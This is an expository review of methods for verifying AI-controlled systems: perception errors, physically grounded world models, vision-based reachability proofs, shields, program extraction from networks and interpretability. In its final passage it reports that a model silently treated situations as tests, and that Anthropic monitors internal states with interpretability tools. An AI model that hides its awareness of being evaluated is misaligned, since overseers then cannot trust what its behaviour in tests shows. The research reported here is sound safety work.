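Manganaris and colleagues explain that every basic condition in signal temporal logic has the form μ(s) ≥ c, where μ turns the state into a number and c is a threshold. For the car and the wall, μ is the gap and c is zero. For a car that must avoid pedestrians, μ could be the distance to the nearest one, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula over pixels. Engineers can train a neural network to estimate the distance, but the constraint then applies to the estimate. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the car can satisfy the formula and still hit the pedestrian.

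A readable policy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the car in the wall example measures the gap with a camera and a neural network and passes the result to the braking rule. At 20 m/s the rule's threshold is 50 metres. The car is 49 metres from the wall, but the network outputs 51, so the policy holds the speed. Half a second later the car has 39 metres left and needs 40 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. A reviewer could read the whole braking rule and find nothing wrong with it.

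If the network's error never exceeds e metres, engineers can repair the proof by adding e to the threshold. The policy then holds the speed only when the reported gap is at least v²/10 + 0.5v + e, so the true gap is at least v²/10 + 0.5v, as the original proof requires. But it is hard to find an e that holds for every image the camera could take, including those taken in fog or with the sun low over the road.

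### Turning images into lists of objects

Engineers can convert each image into a list of objects before the policy receives it. Delfosse and colleagues built Atari agents that used such lists, which is why the team could read the Pong tree and find its fault. Lists also make it easy to write constraints such as "stay at least 1 metre from every pedestrian on the list".

But some errors in the list make the constraint easier to satisfy. If the detector misses the only pedestrian, the list contains none, and every action satisfies the constraint. Atari games show a small set of objects that look much the same every time, whereas pedestrians vary and can be half hidden behind a parked van. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, note that splitting images into objects reliably is difficult in real physical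 systems.

### World models with physical variables inside

Many world models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and predict how these numbers will change. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) points out that the training objective does not specify physical quantities, so researchers have to measure whether the latent variables contain them. In its experiments, changing what the model had to predict changed which quantities a simple linear formula could recover from the latent variables.

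*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) gives a formal definition. There must be a function v that translates the latent state z into the physical state, such that

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z))

for every z. Here dyn is the model's prediction step and dyn_phys is the true physics. Predicting and then translating must therefore give the same result as translating first and then applying the physics.

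Suppose the water in a tank is x metres above its target level, and this excess halves at every step. The model stores z = 3x + 1 and predicts z′ = 0.5z + 0.5. When the excess is 2 metres, z is 7 and the model predicts 4, which converts back to the correct excess of 1 metre. An engineer could write a constraint on the water level and check it in this model.

Mao and colleagues developed a way to train models that approximate this. They assume that engineers know the form of the equations of motion but not constants such as masses. They also assume that sensors give a rough range for each physical variable, as GPS does for position. Their preferred version trains in three stages:

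1. Train a network to compress images and reconstruct them.
2. Train a second network to turn each compressed image into physical variables that agree with the rough ranges.
3. Fit the unknown constants in the equations so that predictions agree with the ranges at later times.

The team tested the method on cart-pole, LunarLander and Donkey Car, a small self-driving racing platform. On Donkey Car, it predicted the next 30 steps better than purely neural predictors or a version of SINDy did. On the other two tasks, it also recovered physical constants such as the pole's mass with small errors. Those errors can't be measured on Donkey Car because its true constants are unknown.

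A safety monitor could use such a model to check whether a car's predicted position is in an occupied lane. But the experiments measured average errors, and a proof needs a limit on the largest error. The rough ranges were made by adding artificial noise to the true states, so a real sensor with a constant bias might give worse results. The method also requires knowing the form of the equations in advance, which is realistic for a car but much less so for a kitchen full of dishes.

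### Putting the camera inside the proof

To prove that a closed loop with a camera is safe, a verifier needs a function that maps each state to an image. No equation does this for a real street, so researchers train a neural network to generate the image the camera would record. The verifier then tracks sets of states through this network, the policy and the dynamics.

According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), Sydney Katz and colleagues used this approach in 2022 for an aircraft that steers by camera while taxiing. Their image generator takes the aircraft's state and random numbers, which let it produce different images of the same scene. Cai and colleagues verified the taxiing system in 2025 and introduced a harder task, emergency braking. In the greyscale version of the braking task, they could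 not determine whether 38 per cent of the starting states were safe, and they did not verify the colour version.

The random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which values correspond to real conditions. The verifier therefore has to allow a wide range of values, including some that yield images no camera would produce.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the random numbers from their image generator, so it draws exactly one image for each state. They also train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the policy's action. They find these parts by covering small patches of real images and measuring how much the action changes. They also penalize the generator when its image leads to a different action from the real one. On MountainCar, this penalty reduced the average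 error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate.

If the penalty is too strong, the generator fits one policy instead of the camera. Engineers would have to check its accuracy again before reusing it with another policy.

The team tested the method on four tasks with two to four state variables, using proofs that cover 20 steps, which is only 0.4 seconds in cart-pole. For cart-pole, the property was that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright. The verifier took just over 13 minutes and left 8 per cent of the starting states undecided. When it halved the range of every variable instead of choosing the variable that most affected the actions, it left 22 per cent undecided. Most of the remaining imprecision came from the images, because a wide range of states produces a wide range of images and therefore of possible actions.

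These proofs apply to the loop with drawn images. On the three simplest tasks, runs with drawn images differed from runs with real ones by less than 1 per cent of the range of each state variable. On a braking task in the driving simulator CARLA, the difference was 4.5 per cent, only slightly below the 5.3 per cent for a generator with random numbers. A proof for the real camera would need a margin for this difference.

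Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. Their generator can produce several images of the same state because it takes extra inputs, each a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the lighting. A proof then covers every condition within those ranges, but not conditions the inputs don't describe, such as a muddy lens. Their generator also reproduced new images more accurately than the older generators did, with up to 130 times fewer parameters.

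They combined this with a new verification procedure that divides the starting states into cells and settles each cell either by proving it safe or by finding a run from it that fails. The procedure first searches for failures by simulation, then tries proofs that need increasing amounts of computation on the remaining cells. On the greyscale braking task, using the older image generator with random numbers, it settled every starting state, including the 38 per cent that the earlier verifier could not. On the colour version, using their own generator, it settled more than 80 per cent.

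### A small safety layer around a large policy

A shield avoids the need to analyse the policy. The shield that Selvaraj and colleagues proved safe checks each acceleration the driving algorithm requests, and the proof holds however many parameters the algorithm has. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building such checks into hardware, so that a drone, for example, could not act until a secure chip had confirmed that the action complied with a formal rule.

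The layer still needs to know the state. Radar can measure a car's distance from a wall, and sensors in a robot arm's joints can measure its position, so the layer can stop the car or keep the arm inside a marked area without interpreting any images. But to stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in a microwave, it again needs a perception network, this time to recognise the bowl. Delgrange argues more generally that methods that build verification into training, including shields, either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need known, differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

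These limits matter for vision-language-action policies, which now control many experimental robots. Such a policy takes camera images and an instruction like "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. It typically has billions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as each policy that Geng and colleagues verified, which had about 37,000. The constraints are also harder to write, because the instruction can be almost anything.

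*Pre-VLA* (2026) covers run-time verification for these policies, which means checking the robot's behaviour as it operates, with the aim of intervening before something goes wrong. A run-time check can prevent a particular accident without anyone understanding the policy. A guarantee for every run would also require a proven backup action. Stopping may be enough for an arm that only has to stay inside a marked area, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil could cause an accident by stopping suddenly.

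### Turning a trained network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using neural networks to learn a task but not to perform it. Networks help during learning because training can improve them gradually, whereas searching through all possible programs is hopelessly slow. After training, they no longer have this advantage. If someone can express what the network learned as ordinary code, the code should run about as efficiently, and a verifier can check it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. An AI could write the code directly, or a second AI could extract it from the network.

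Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the second option on small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state between items. Their method works in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without reducing its accuracy.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
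4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce how the labels change.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. At each step, the extracted program takes the next digit of each number and the carry from the previous step. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries 1 when at least two of them are. To add 1 and 1, it outputs 0 and carries 1, then outputs the carried 1, which gives binary 10. This is the addition program from Tegmark's talk, and the team wrote its Dafny proof by hand.

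The benchmark had 62 tasks, all of which a network had already learned perfectly, and the method extracted a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write each program from examples, solved 30 tasks but missed 13 of the 32 that the extraction method solved. Language models have improved greatly since that comparison in early 2024. Writing code directly now looks like the stronger option, as the game programs by Lehrach and colleagues and the certificates by Cao and colleagues suggest.

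The method assumes that a network moves between a limited number of distinct states, so it fails when the network calculates with continuous quantities, as most controllers do with speeds and angles. Noise in the hidden states also caused failures, because a few wrong entries in the table of transitions could prevent the search from finding a formula. The method did recover programs for three tasks based on Newton's laws with whole-number inputs (free motion, gravity and a spring), but it failed on one with a magnetic field.

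Even correct code can be hard to read. When the team skipped the second step, simplification, the program for adding the last five numbers began with the constants 198, −11, −3 and 483 and mixed its variables together at every step. With simplification, the program just stored the last five numbers and added them.

The largest hidden state in the benchmark had 81 numbers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. Extracting a verified program from an entire large model would be far harder.

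### How well can people read large networks?

For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely, by splitting them into parts that people can follow and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

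Besides difficulty, Lindsey gives urgency as a reason for Anthropic's decision, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning and researchers need ways to inspect what happens inside them. The change of priorities is evidence that full understanding will not arrive soon, but it does not show that it is impossible.

Some researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting large neural networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is the usual explanation for why networks are hard to read. In the last layer of one well-known image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the network's design, but not its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata believes that people can now understand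 most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that short descriptions can capture what neurons in language models do.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a language model with 8 billion parameters that responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about a Gospel whose author is John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

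This could help an engineer find out why a robot made a mistake. A safety proof must cover every case and limit the size of each effect, and a description such as "makes the word John more likely" gives no such limit. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so understanding them one at a time does not immediately show what they do together.

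Another approach translates a network's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they helped the researchers detect cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

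According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On a robot, such a monitor might report that the policy's internal state represents a pedestrian ahead. The braking proof would still need the distance to that pedestrian in metres and a bound on the error in that distance.
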